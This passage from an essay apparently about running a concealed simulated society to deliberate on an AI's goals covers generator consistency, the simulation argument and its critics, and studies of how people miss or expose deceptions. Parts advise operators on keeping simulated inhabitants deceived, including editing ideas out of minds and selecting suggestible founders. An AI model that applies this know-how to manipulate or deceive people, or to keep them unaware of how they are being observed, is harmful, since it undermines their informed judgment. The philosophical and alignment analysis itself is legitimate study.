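If the chance p that any two letters conflict is one in a million, the 1,000 letters from the first ten ships form 499,500 pairs and about 0.5 expected contradictions. The expected number rises to about 50 after a century, with 10,000 letters, and to about 1,250 after 500 years, with 50,000 letters. To keep it at 0.5 for the whole run, the software would have to reduce p to one in 2.5 billion.

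Real letters are less uniform than this. Most pairs have no subject in common, while two accounts of the same flood are far more likely than one in a million to contradict each other. Comparing pairs also isn't enough, because three claims can be inconsistent together even when any two of them could be true. For example, one cousin may remember the bridge as older than the church, another the church as older than the mill, and a third the mill as older than the bridge.

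Computer scientists have studied how to generate consistent details of an object without ever generating the whole. In *On the Implementation of Huge Random Objects*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Nussboim (2009) consider objects far too large to write out, such as a random network with more points than any computer could store. A user may ask about any part of the object, and a fast program has to answer as though all of it existed. The program computes each answer by a fixed rule from the question and a short random seed, without keeping track of its earlier answers. The same question therefore gets the same answer in year 3 and in year 480, and the operators have to store only the seed.

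Answers can look right and still describe something impossible. Goldreich and colleagues therefore also require truthfulness, which means the program must always produce an object of the intended type, even where a user couldn't tell the difference. Suppose the mainland has a billion families and a billion houses, with one family in each. A program could use the seed to compute a random-looking house number from each family's name. Islanders who wrote to 1,000 families would almost certainly find nothing wrong. If they wrote to 50,000, the chance that at least two of those families shared an address would be about 71%.

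The remedy is a random permutation, a shuffle in which every house comes up exactly once. Luby and Rackoff had already found a way to compute such a shuffle one entry at a time. Their method also works in reverse, so the software can tell an islander who lives in a particular house. Five centuries of correspondence would demand far more resources than early experiments, and Goldreich and colleagues warn that a flaw those experiments miss may later cause a failure in such a use.

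A seed suits things that don't change, such as a coastline, a street plan or a list of past kings. It is less suited to a living correspondent, whose next letter has to depend on what the islanders wrote last year. For that, the software needs to record everything it has revealed and draw each new detail from those still consistent with the record. Records can also make some static objects easier to generate. Goldreich and colleagues mention a difficult family of questions that Bogdanov and Wee answered with a program that stores its earlier answers. Doing so without storage remained an open problem.

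*Local-Access Generators for Basic Random Graph Models* (Biswas, Rubinfeld and Yodpinyanee, 2017) shows what record-keeping involves in a simple case. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, numbered in order, and any two of them know each other with a probability of 1%. An islander asks for Anna's acquaintances one by one, and the software has just named number 12. Drawing the length of the gap to her next acquaintance is quicker than making a separate random choice for number 13, then 14, and so on. The software can calculate the probabilities it needs for this; for example, the chance that Anna knows none of the next 27 people is 0.99²⁷, or about 76%. If the next name is number 40, the software has also settled that numbers 13 to 39 don't know Anna, so none of them may ever list her as an acquaintance.

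Naming a random acquaintance is harder, because every answer changes the odds for everyone else in town. Anna has about 100 acquaintances. After several hundred random answers, all of them have probably come up, so anyone still unnamed is almost certainly a stranger to her. Biswas and colleagues deal with this by dividing the town into groups with about the same expected number of acquaintances in each, and filling in a group only when a question involves it. Each answer takes little time even for an enormous town, and the answers stay consistent even if the questioner knows exactly how the program works.

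Their method relies on every acquaintance being independent of the others, which gives them a formula for the odds. There is no such formula for history, so nobody can calculate the probability that a port with this harbour, that flood and those three feuding families also had a plague in year 212.

There are also objects that no fast program can imitate. Goldreich and colleagues prove this assuming that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their example is an object that reverses such a function for any value the user picks. On the mainland, this would be something like a scholar who can break every cipher. The islanders could encipher a message, send it to the scholar and compare the reply with the original, so they would notice if the software produced a wrong answer.

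The operators can keep such a scholar out of the cover story, but a long correspondence may create hard puzzles by accident. Every new letter has to fit all the earlier ones, like a new word in a nearly full crossword, and computer scientists know of no method that solves every puzzle of this kind quickly. The software can make its task easier by including fewer specific facts. If a cousin never mentions a date or a price, for example, later letters have less to match, but after a few decades the islanders may become suspicious that everyone on the mainland is so vague.

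### Contradictions in current generators

Software can already generate a world for someone to walk around in, but the world doesn't stay consistent for long. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that generates a scene frame by frame as the user moves through it. The company reported that scenes stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory reached back about a minute. Newer models may last longer. An islander would expect to find a house where it stood eighty years ago. An ordinary video game can keep the house in place because it stores the house as data.

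Machine-written stories are closer to the mainland letters. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,000 prompts to a range of language models and asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, although many models wrote much less. Another model then searched each story for contradictions and had to quote the conflicting passages. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words, or about one in every eleven stories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.305 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, while the worst model had 3.664. Two systems that add planning or revision steps had 0.674 and 1.033, so extra steps alone did not guarantee consistency. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best probably make fewer mistakes.

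The true rates are probably higher than these counts, because the checking model misses many errors. In a test by Li and colleagues, it found 550 of 1,000 errors planted in 200 stories, while two professional writers found only 171.

Contradictions were most common in factual details and the order of events. Those about geography and dates also spanned the longest distances, with an average gap of about 30% of the story between the two conflicting passages. These weaknesses would be a problem for software that has to maintain a mainland. Li and colleagues could inspect the word-by-word probabilities of two models, and found that the models' uncertainty was 12% and 19% higher in the contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. The operators could therefore have their software check its records whenever its uncertainty rose.

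The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, not to its square as the pair calculation would suggest. This is probably because a model writing a story has the earlier text as input, whereas the letters in that calculation were invented separately. *ConWriter* (2026), which describes a system that adds memory, checking and repair while a language model writes, even found that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long. It cautions that this rate can fall simply because a small number of detected errors is spread over more words.

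At 300 words each, the island's 50,000 letters total 15 million words. At GPT-5's rate, they would contain about 170 contradictions, or roughly 270 after correcting for the checker's misses and false alarms. This estimate covers only contradictions between passages within about 9,000 words of each other, the length of one of GPT-5's stories, or thirty letters. It leaves out any contradiction between a letter from year 50 and one from year 300, though the islanders can keep both in the same archive.

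Better models would lower these numbers, and so would fewer letters. If the ship brought ten letters a year instead of 100, the expected number of these short-range contradictions would fall from roughly 270 to 27. The number of pairs of letters across the 500 years would fall from 1.25 billion to 12.5 million.

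## What inhabitants can infer when nothing goes wrong

The inhabitants may come to suspect that they live in a simulation even if the operators make no mistakes and nobody ever observes an anomaly, such as two letters that contradict each other or a house that has moved. The best-known argument for that idea starts from ordinary beliefs about computers and what people would do with them, so it doesn't depend on anything going wrong.

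### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom's 2003 paper, which made the case for on-demand detail, is mainly an argument about numbers:

1. A mind doesn't have to run on living cells. A suitable computer program could have experiences like ours.
2. A technologically mature civilization could run an enormous number of simulations of people like its own ancestors, using only a tiny part of its computing power.
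3. Let s be the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to maturity, w the fraction of those that want to run such simulations, and N the average number that a willing civilization runs. If each simulation holds about as many people as one real history, the simulated fraction of all people with experiences like ours is swN / (swN + 1).
4. Because N is enormous, this fraction is close to 1 unless s or w is close to 0.
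5. People with no other information about which group they belong to should take the fraction as their own probability of being simulated.

If one civilization in 1,000 survives, one survivor in 100 is willing to run simulations, and each of those runs a billion, then swN is 10,000 and the simulated fraction is 99.99%.

Bostrom calls the fifth step a bland indifference principle and defends it by comparison with a stretch of DNA that has no visible effect. If 60% of people carry this DNA and you know nothing else relevant, you should think there is a 60% chance that you carry it too.

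Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach maturity, almost none of the mature ones run such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. Birch (2012) points out in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism* that someone who is 70% confident that one of the first two is true must assign a probability of at least about 30% to living in a simulation. Bostrom speaks of a "substantial probability" and usually declines to give a number.

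Any community that understands computers can follow this reasoning. A world that began with the knowledge of 1600 and developed at the pace of real history would reach it in year 403. The islanders lack the second step and cannot estimate N, which is one advantage the operators gain by holding technology back.

### A society close to building its own

The simulation argument gets stronger as a society approaches the power to run simulations. Bostrom points out that evidence against the first two possibilities is evidence for the third, that the society is living in a simulation. A society that nears maturity without meeting a fatal danger has less reason to believe the first, that civilizations rarely survive. Suppose a philosopher in year 410 treats the three possibilities as exclusive and gives each a one-in-three chance. By year 480 her successors have lived through the dangerous inventions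 and lowered the first to 10%. If the other two share the rest equally, the chance of living in a simulation has risen from 33% to 45%. When the universities start planning to simulate historical people, the second possibility, that mature civilizations rarely run such simulations, becomes less likely too.

A society may be able to infer that it is probably simulated without thinking it likely that anyone will run simulations. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) replaces Bostrom's fraction with the expected ratio of simulated to real people like us, calculated on the assumption that we are not simulated. In his example, there is a 90% chance on that assumption that simulated people like us never exist, and a 10% chance that there are 100 of them for every real one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, and he proves that the odds of being simulated are then at least 10 to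 1. If being a real person in a history with simulations gets one unit of probability, being a real person in a history without them gets nine. By the indifference principle, being a simulated person in the first kind of history gets 100, so the odds of being simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

The weak spot is the 10%, which a philosopher need not keep after seeing what follows from it. She could decide that if she is real, simulated people will almost certainly never be common, which would shrink both sides of the comparison.

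Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene have both claimed that people who discover simulations already running in their world should become confident that they are simulated themselves. Thomas disagrees, because most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations of their own. He imagines a ground-level world that runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more. That makes 10,100 simulated worlds, and 99% of them run no simulations. If all the worlds have equal populations, the odds of being in a simulated one start at 10,100 to 1. People who learn that their own world runs simulations must be in the ground-level world or one of the first 100 simulated worlds, so their odds fall to 100 to 1. The discovery makes it less likely that they are simulated, though they still very probably are.

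An operator could reassure inhabitants that they aren't simulated by letting them succeed in simulating people. Their success would be evidence against being in a simulation, because such projects would rarely succeed in a simulated world, especially if simulators usually stop them to save computing power. Letting them succeed would use a lot of it, since the operators' computer would have to run the inner worlds as well.

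### Objections to the argument

Birch objects that Bostrom is sceptical only where it suits his argument. To estimate what mature civilizations could compute, Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computers. To apply the indifference principle, he needs us to have no evidence that we are flesh and blood, since such evidence should settle the question. Yet our grounds for believing that we have physical hands seem at least as good as our grounds for any claim about planet-sized computers. These three claims cannot all be true, so Birch concludes that the argument fails unless Bostrom can explain why our belief that we have hands is more doubtful than our beliefs about such computers.

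Birch rejects the reply that simulated people can at least infer a lower limit on real computing power, since a real computer must be as powerful as any computer it simulates. The simulators need not build the inner computer, Birch answers, because they could give a single observer the experience of seeing one. A simulated person can safely infer only that at least one civilization has run at least one simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, raises the related worry that the simulation argument undermines itself. Our descendants' simulated universes would have to fit inside ours and so would be smaller. By the same logic, whoever simulates us lives in a universe larger than ours and is not our descendant.

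Bostrom replies to this kind of objection by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, the third possibility is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is reliable and the original reasoning works. So one of the three possibilities holds either way. Birch grants that something like this argument can be rescued, but denies that it yields a probability. If you hear that 60% of people carry the DNA sequence, and also that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure, it is no longer clear what probability you should assign to being a carrier.

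Birch allows one exception. The argument could survive if real and simulated people had equally good evidence about the limits of computing, though he sees no reason to assume that they do. In a concealed simulation, the operators decide how good the inhabitants' evidence is. If they copy Earth's physics faithfully, what the inhabitants learn about computers is also true outside. If they invent a world of magic, Birch's objection applies in full, and the inhabitants' best estimate of N is worthless.

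Distinguishing two versions of the argument also removes some of the apparent arbitrariness. In the first, you start from your ordinary picture of the world, which contains many more simulated people than real ones, and admit that you can't tell which of them you are. This version fails because your picture includes details that let you tell. A philosopher who expects her descendants to simulate her era doesn't expect them to reproduce the water stain on her study ceiling. She can see the stain, so by her own picture she is one of the real people.

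The second version starts from what she should have believed before she saw anything. Suppose a world has one real history and nine simulated ones, and the stain appears in exactly one of the ten. The chance that it appears in the real history is one in ten, because nothing about a stain makes it more likely to appear there. She now has to consider other maps, including ones that place her city inside a simulation. This also gives her a reason to doubt where she is while keeping her general picture.

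An inhabitant's estimate of whether she is simulated depends on which worlds she judges similar enough to deserve equal weight, and there is no agreed way to make that judgment. A far-fetched world with a trillion simulated cities may also outweigh a plausible world with one real city, whatever the evidence for the plausible one, unless she gives crowded worlds less weight in advance. Able and honest thinkers could therefore study the argument for a century and reach anything from near-certainty that they are simulated to no firm view.

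### Motives, and simulations without a flaw

In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks why anyone would simulate a whole world and deceive its inhabitants. The simulation argument is supposed to rest on what we think intelligent beings are likely to want, so he thinks it is much weaker whenever its defenders answer "who knows why they'd do it?" A research project could use a much more local simulation, and running a whole world for recreation would be rather sadistic. Neither purpose explains why the simulators would deceive the inhabitants so extensively.

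He also doubts that software could have experiences like ours. He favours a picture of the brain in which large electrical rhythms and the firing of single nerve cells affect each other, and fine timing matters. A program might represent those rhythms without having them.

In reply, Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, lists motives people already have for running simulations, such as science, engineering and prediction. He also notes that brains are noisy, so they can't depend on exact synchrony, and a simulation's timing only needs to be as precise as the noise allows. He then asks his opponent to grant just a 10% chance that conscious, humanlike simulated people are possible, and a 10% chance that people outside simulations will create many of them. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, which he considers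 enough to take the idea seriously. Godfrey-Smith reports that Chalmers himself puts the chance that we live in a simulation at about 25%.

A concealed deliberation would answer two of Godfrey-Smith's questions, because its operators have both a motive and a reason to deceive. It gives much less support to the claim that there are many simulated people. One run of the island settlement contains 7,250 people, compared with the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived on Earth. Someone who considered only population would give the island almost no weight, so inhabitants who suspect this kind of simulation need evidence from their own surroundings.

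An anomaly could give inhabitants evidence that they are simulated, but they can't get evidence against it in the same way. Chalmers holds that nobody can rule out a perfect simulation. Whatever you observe in an ordinary world, you would also observe in a perfect copy of it, so no observation changes the odds between the two. Careful operators can keep anomalies from making the inhabitants suspicious, but that care can't reduce a suspicion the inhabitants have already reached through argument.

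A coherent world is evidence against careless simulations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that most programs that produced a simulated life would produce a poor, fragmented and chaotic one, and that we have no right to assume in advance that anyone designed ours to be better. An inhabitant who reasons this way will rightly dismiss random programs, but her reasoning does not rule out a simulation whose operators worked hard to make it coherent.

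Godfrey-Smith thinks that anyone who suspects they are in a simulation must also suspect that their memories are invented and their background knowledge is worthless. Chalmers thinks that most beliefs formed in a perfect simulation are true, because they are about the simulated world, which contains real (if digital) tables and neighbours. Godfrey-Smith is right about the founders, whose memories of the mainland are invented. But Chalmers's view fits a woman born in year 200, who really did grow up with the brother she remembers and is wrong mainly about where the ship comes from.

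### Clues from the world's purpose

The inhabitants may notice how well their world provides the conditions the operators need for good reflection. War would interrupt the debate and might burn the archive, so a sensible design makes war unlikely. The founders include an unusual number of people who like to think. Somebody has also put a question about values at the centre of public life, which on the island is the charter's question about a ruler who could do anything.

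Isolation is a different kind of clue that a world is simulated. Chalmers argues that it would be hard to simulate only New York, because New Yorkers travel, telephone and remember people elsewhere, so the simulators would soon need most of the Earth. He allows that a fairly isolated population in an earlier age might be easier. An islander could work out that a world like the island would be easier to simulate than a more connected one.

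Thomas gives the standard rule for weighing this evidence, which is to multiply the odds that you are simulated by the probability of the observation if you are, divided by its probability if you are not. If 60% of worlds built for deliberation go three centuries without a war, and 20% of ordinary remote islands do, then the islanders' long peace triples the odds that they are simulated. If remote islands are nearly always peaceful, it barely changes the odds. The islanders would have trouble finding out which is true, because they know only one island well.

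Bostrom has called similar reasoning about our own lives weak and speculative. Some people suspect that simulators would prefer interesting subjects, so a famous person has more reason than a dull one to worry about being simulated. Thomas objects that a dull life may belong to a world simulated for its interesting people. Likewise, a shepherd who never speaks in the assembly can't conclude from his silence that nobody is watching it. These guesses are weak mainly because we don't know what simulators want, whereas inhabitants who had correctly guessed the purpose of their simulation would know which features to look for.

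The operators could make the world look less convenient by adding a famine, a feud or an incompetent king. If simulated people can suffer, this would harm them just to hide the simulation. It would be more decent to let the assembly spend most of its time on ordinary problems such as drains and grazing rights.

### Deliberators who invent the proposal

Deliberators can interpret the clues much more easily once they have thought of a concealed deliberation, and the operators' cover story may give them good reason to think of it. If the story includes an AI project, capable people will spend years working out how to set the AI's goal. They may well think of indirect normativity, then of using simulated deliberators, and then of hiding the simulation from those deliberators, for the same reasons the designers outside did.

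A community with a century to work on it could complete every step in that sequence. Once its members have written the proposal, they can compare it with their own world. The proposal supplies the motive that Godfrey-Smith found missing and explains the deception. It also describes a peaceful society with many thinkers and a lasting interest in what an all-powerful agent should do, and they may be living in one.

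Inventing the proposal is weak evidence that a society is simulated. By Thomas's rule, it matters only if people in a simulation are more likely to come up with the proposal than people outside one. Any society trying to build a safe AI will probably think of something similar, as ours has. But the invention does turn a vague possibility, which people had no reason to weigh, into a definite one that they can compare with what they see.

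The operators could leave AI out of the cover story, but their answer would be less exact. More drastically, a commenter on *[Paper] On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, a LessWrong discussion of Birch's article, suggested that the simulators could edit the idea of a simulation out of its inventor's mind and disguise the gap as a brief illness. The commenter wondered how they could be sure that this worked smoothly, and thought they might leave the idea alone in a few runs to see whether people started looking for glitches. In a community of thousands working on the same problem, they would have to do this to one inventor after another. It might be safer to let the idea arrive early, as an old story or a student's paradox, and let people lose interest in it.

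### Five clues and a calculation

An islander who has learned enough to consider whether she is in a simulation might start with odds of 1 to 99, the same 1% that Chalmers's bargain leaves. She notes five things about her world: the long peace, the number of able thinkers, the charter's question, the isolation, and a ship that brings whatever the island needs except instruments. She judges each three times as likely in a simulation as in an ordinary world, and treats them as independent.

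| Clues counted | Odds of being in a simulation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| Two | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| Three | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| Four | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| Five | 243 to 99, or about 2.5 to 1 | 71% |

Suppose an inhabitant notices five clues, each of which triples the odds that her world is a simulation. No single clue would worry her much, but together they multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243. She ends up thinking her world is more likely than not a simulation, though she has never seen anything go wrong in it.

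An islander's conclusion depends as much on how likely she thought a simulation was at the start as on the clues she finds. If she starts at Chalmers's 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, the same five clues bring her to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If she starts at one in a million, they bring her to about one in 4,000. An islander who has never met Bostrom's argument probably starts nearer one in a million, so keeping the argument from her may do more to keep her unaware than removing two or three clues.

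The assumption most likely to fail is that the clues are independent. If a band of scholarly exiles founded the island because they disliked violence, that one fact would explain the peace, the thinkers and the charter's question, even in an ordinary world. Once she has counted the peace, the other two would add almost no evidence, leaving her with effectively three clues instead of five and a probability of 21%. If one cause explained all five, she would effectively have a single clue and a probability of 2.9%. In an intermediate case, the first clue triples the odds and each later one multiplies them by only 1.5. The total factor is then 3 × 1.5⁴, or about 15, and the probability is about 13%.

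For designers, this means a cover story is safer when one ordinary event explains many of the world's oddities than when each has its own explanation. The exile does this well, and leaves the islanders to wonder only why their history began in a way that suits philosophers so well.

Dependence between the features can also strengthen the evidence for simulation. Suppose each of the five features appears in 30% of simulations and 10% of ordinary worlds, but simulators who want one want all five. The full set then appears in 30% of simulations. If the features are unrelated in ordinary worlds, the full set appears in only one in 100,000 of them, and the factor is 30,000 instead of 243. The islander has no data on how often such features occur together in either kind of world. She has probably also chosen her five clues after the fact and ignored the toothache, the dull sermons and the boundary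 disputes, which nobody would include in a world made for reflection. A cautious islander would treat the 71% as a sign that the question deserves attention, but would put little trust in the figure.

### Living with the probability

Even a high probability of being in a simulation may change little about how someone lives. Chalmers gives the hypothesis one chance in four and still answers his critics in philosophy journals. Bostrom says we should do roughly the same things whether or not we are in a simulation, and recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals. Aaronson would put a simulation that he could never detect at about number 4,385 on his list of worries. Chalmers replied that the question still has a true answer, since anyone running a simulation can see that the people inside it are simulated.

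Thomas quotes an argument by Peter Jenkins that simulators would probably stop a simulation at about the time its inhabitants could build their own, so long-range planning beyond that date would be futile. A community that believed this would see little point in a debate meant to last five centuries.

Most people who take the simulation argument seriously carry on as before because they don't know what the simulators want. A deliberator who has reinvented the proposal still has to bring in the hay and still has the same reasons to oppose cruelty, but she also has a specific guess about which of her acts someone outside the simulation might be waiting for. When the charter next comes up for revision, she could word a clause with that observer in mind, and her neighbours would see it as just another amendment.

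## How people notice, dismiss and pool anomalies

An anomaly does no harm to a concealed simulation until somebody notices it and doesn't explain it away. Suppose a fault in the program moves a boulder on the island two metres overnight. The shepherd who passes it every morning may not see the difference. If he does, he may decide that he misremembered, or mention it at supper to people who assume he was drunk. The secret is in danger only if he writes down what he saw and somebody else has written down something similar. Most people are bad at noticing anomalies, but communities with good records can be much better at comparing reports of them, though this may take centuries.

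### Misreading a playing card

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each. Some had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second, stopping once the student had described it correctly twice in a row.

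On average, the students needed 28 milliseconds to recognize a normal card and 114 to recognize a trick card. They recognized every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognize about one trick card in ten even after a full second.

Until the students identified a card correctly, they usually saw something more sensible. All but one of the 28 reported an ordinary card at some point, mistaking the red six of spades for a six of hearts or seeing it as black. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students saw the red spades and clubs as a compromise between red and black, describing the colour as purple, rusty black or black in red light. Sixteen became confused, and one of them said after looking at a red spade, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

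Six students felt that something was wrong with the position of the symbols, which look upside down to someone who mistakes a black heart for a spade. Four of them went on to recognize the card, but the other two never did, even though they had noticed the detail that reveals the trick. An islander could likewise be bothered for years by a side effect of some flaw without working out its cause.

For a long simulation, the most worrying result is that students recognized trick cards faster once they had already recognized one. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognize a trick card if it was the first card of any kind they saw. Those who had already recognized one trick card needed 230, and those who had seen two or three needed only 84. Practice with normal cards gave no such help. Bruner and Postman could not completely separate the effect of practice from that of expecting tricks, but the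 pattern suggests that people are most likely to miss an anomaly if they have never noticed one before.

Bruner and Postman thought that people actively resist seeing what they don't expect, but this interpretation is disputed. FORRT's replication database entry for *On the Perception of Incongruity* lists only one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011, and describes the outcome as mixed. Horner and Tung called their findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". People may just be slower with anything unfamiliar. Either way, the delay would help the operators.

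The simulation's operators should not expect too much from the trick-card experiment, because the students saw each card only briefly. When they had a full second to look, they recognized nine trick cards in ten, and a simulated islander can stare at a misplaced boulder all afternoon. The experiment is a better guide to flaws that are brief and leave no trace, such as a bird that flickers in flight.

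### A stranger changes into another stranger

People can also fail to notice that the person they are talking to has been replaced. In an experiment published in 1998, a man with a map stopped pedestrians on the Cornell University campus and asked for directions. After ten or fifteen seconds, two others carried a door between him and the pedestrian. Behind it, he swapped places with one of the carriers, who had an identical map and went on asking for directions. The two men wore different clothes, were about five centimetres apart in height and had clearly different voices. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change.

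All seven pedestrians who noticed the change were about as old as the experimenters, while those who missed it were older. The psychologists suspected that people look closely at members of their own group and see others mainly as types. So they repeated the experiment dressed as construction workers and approached only students, the group that had always noticed before. This time 4 of 12 noticed. One student who missed the change said she had simply seen a construction worker.

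On the island, the software that plays the ship's crew could probably mix up two sailors without the islanders noticing, as long as they saw them only as sailors. The risk is much higher with a sailor whom an islander has known for fifteen years and perhaps hopes to marry. The pedestrians also had no reason to compare the two men and no portrait of either, whereas an islander who sketched the crew every year would have twenty drawings of a sailor's face by the time he retired.

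### Thirty years of true reports

A person can keep a false belief by missing an anomaly, or by examining the evidence carefully and rejecting it. For almost three decades, the Japanese intelligence officer Hiroo Onoda rejected evidence that the Second World War had ended. The army had sent him to Lubang in the Philippines in December 1944 with orders to hold out until it came back, and he surrendered in March 1974. Three soldiers stayed with him at first, but one gave himself up in 1950 and the other two died in gunfights, the second in 1972.

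The authorities tried to tell them that the war was over by dropping leaflets, a general's surrender order, and family letters and photographs, and by sending search parties with loudspeakers. Onoda checked this material for faults and found some. The Independent quotes him as saying that the leaflets "were filled with mistakes so I judged it was a plot by the Americans".

h2g2's *No Surrender for Hiroo Ononda*, a volunteer-written summary of Onoda's memoir, gives more examples. Onoda concluded that the leaflet was fake because its surrender order cited a "Direct Imperial Order", something he had never heard of. After his last companion, Kinshichi Kozuka, died, searchers left newspapers in the jungle that reported the death. The reports did not mention the waistband Kozuka wore for luck, on which friends and relatives had each sewn a stitch. Onoda took the omission as proof that Americans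 had doctored the articles without knowing what the waistband meant.

An island historian would use the same methods on letters from the mainland. Onoda applied them to genuine documents and concluded they were fake, because he treated every mistake as a sign of forgery and ignored how often honest people make mistakes. Reporters leave things out, for example, and a leaflet written in hasty Japanese can still be true.

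He also reinterpreted facts he accepted to fit his story. According to the Taipei Times (2014), he believed that the appeals came from a puppet government the United States had installed in Tokyo, and he took American planes of the Vietnam War as evidence that his own war was continuing. In 1972 his brother and sister spoke to him from a helicopter. h2g2 reports that he recognized their voices but decided that Japanese intelligence had staged the search to gather information before an invasion. When he read that his old commander, Major Taniguchi, was selling books, he assumed this was a disguise.

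Onoda's companions did little to correct him. According to Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* (2014), his book tells how he convinced himself and them that the appeals were enemy ploys. The four men depended on one another, had one leader, and pooled their reasons for disbelief. After one of them left and came back with a search party, the other three found the appeals unconvincing and became more cautious.

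According to Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* (2015), a young traveller named Norio Suzuki came to Lubang alone in 1974 to look for Onoda. Onoda later wrote that he might have shot Suzuki if Suzuki had not been wearing thick woollen socks with sandals, which no islander would do. That detail, which no enemy would have thought of, finally got through to him. But he stayed in the jungle until Taniguchi came in person and read him an order to stop fighting, because he needed to hear it from someone who had authority in his own version of events.

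Onoda could dismiss any document because his story included a clever enemy who forged them, so his case may not show that every cover story can survive almost any contrary evidence once people are committed to it. The operators could give the islanders a similar enemy, perhaps mainland rulers who want to break the exiles' spirit. But the islanders would then learn to look for forgeries, and their archive would contain 50,000 of them. They would also be used to the idea that somebody powerful was trying to deceive them.

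Onoda may have known that the war had ended, though he claimed he didn't. He had newspapers and a transistor radio, and the historian Beatrice Trefalt has questioned his claim. His memoir's ghostwriter later wrote that he knew.

Mike Dash History recounts that another Japanese soldier, Shoichi Yokoi, learned by 1952 that the war was over but hid on Guam for another twenty years, because he expected his own side to court-martial and probably execute him as a deserter. From outside, his silence looked much like Onoda's. Inhabitants who have discovered the simulation could also keep quiet, for fear of ridicule or of the operators, so calm on the island doesn't prove that nobody there knows.

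### Choosing people who will believe

Television producers who build false worlds choose their participants carefully. In *Space Cadets*, which Channel 4 broadcast in Britain in December 2005, recruits believed that they were training at a Russian base and that some of them would go into orbit. According to the New Statesman, a plane flew them around for four hours and landed in Suffolk. The producers had filled the base with goods from Moscow and soundproofed it against the bells of a nearby church. After twenty days of lectures and training, the chosen cadets boarded a fibreboard spacecraft for a five-day mission. They looked down on a projection of the Earth, and one of them, a plasterer from Bristol, was visibly moved and called it the best thing he had ever seen.

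There was no weightlessness. One cadet remarked that it was "like we haven't even left the ground" but didn't pursue the thought. A moth that landed on the projection of the Earth nearly ended the hoax, but the cadets went on believing they were in space. Even an actor who was in on the secret said he was only about 70% sure he was still on the ground during the supposed take-off.

The auditions help explain this. The producers had applicants dance blindfolded without music, fed them false answers while they guessed how many rubber eyeballs were in a jar, and asked whether they could see faces in random dots. They turned away anyone with an interest in space or military bases, including anyone who could name more than four *Star Trek* characters. Jones (2006) reported in *Media, January 2006* that, according to the production company, a psychologist had helped choose the participants, who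 all scored highly on suggestibility.

Operators could screen their founders in the same way, but this would select against the qualities they need. Someone who changes an answer about eyeballs to match other people's may do the same in a debate about justice. The screening would also work for only one generation, because the founders' descendants would not be screened.

The hoax was also tiny. Three of the nine recruits were actors, so the producers had to fool six people for about three weeks, and some of them for a few days longer. That is less than half a person-year, or under a millionth of the island's 500,000 person-years.

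### Old records and new methods

Unlike a cadet or a lone soldier, members of a community can write down what they saw, leave the record to others when they die and compare it with what other people wrote. If each islander has a one in a hundred chance of misremembering where a boulder stood, one diary entry about a moved boulder is weak evidence. The chance that three particular people all make that mistake independently is one in a million. This works only if they write before they talk, because otherwise one person's mistake can change what the others remember.

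Real communities have still taken centuries to expose some deceptions. The Donation of Constantine was a decree, probably forged in the eighth century, in which the Roman emperor Constantine supposedly gave the pope authority over Rome and the western half of the empire in the early fourth century. Popes later used it to support their claims to power. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that Constantine's officials could not have written it. Its Latin belonged to a later age, it called Roman officials satraps, a title they did not use, and it mentioned Constantinople as a great seat of the Church before the city had been founded under that name.

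The evidence had been in the text for almost 700 years, longer than the island's whole history. Readers didn't understand well how Latin had changed, and few had any reason to look. Valla had the learning, and he had a reason to look because he worked for a king in conflict with the pope. An island faction that disliked the charter would have a similar reason to study the founders' papers.

The Piltdown Man hoax lasted only 41 years. In 1912 the amateur collector Charles Dawson and the geologist Arthur Smith Woodward announced that remains from a gravel pit in southern England belonged to an early human with a large brain and an apelike jaw. Some anatomists soon objected that the skull and the jaw came from different creatures. They were right. The jaw was an orangutan's, and someone had stained the bones and filed down the teeth.

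Later discoveries in Africa and Asia made the Piltdown find look increasingly strange, because they suggested that humanlike teeth had come before large brains. Buried bones absorb fluorine from groundwater, and in 1949 Kenneth Oakley measured so little of it in the Piltdown bones that they could not be very old. Better tests in 1953 showed that the skull and jaw did not belong together, and a microscope revealed file marks that had been on the teeth since before 1912.

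Everything the operators compose therefore has to withstand methods that nobody in the simulated world has invented yet. On the island, that means the founders' ship, tools and library, and everything that later arrives from the mainland. If the library contains books from three centuries, each has to be written in the language of its time. Letters from the mainland have to show the language changing at a believable pace over 500 years, with old forms surviving longest where an islander would expect them.

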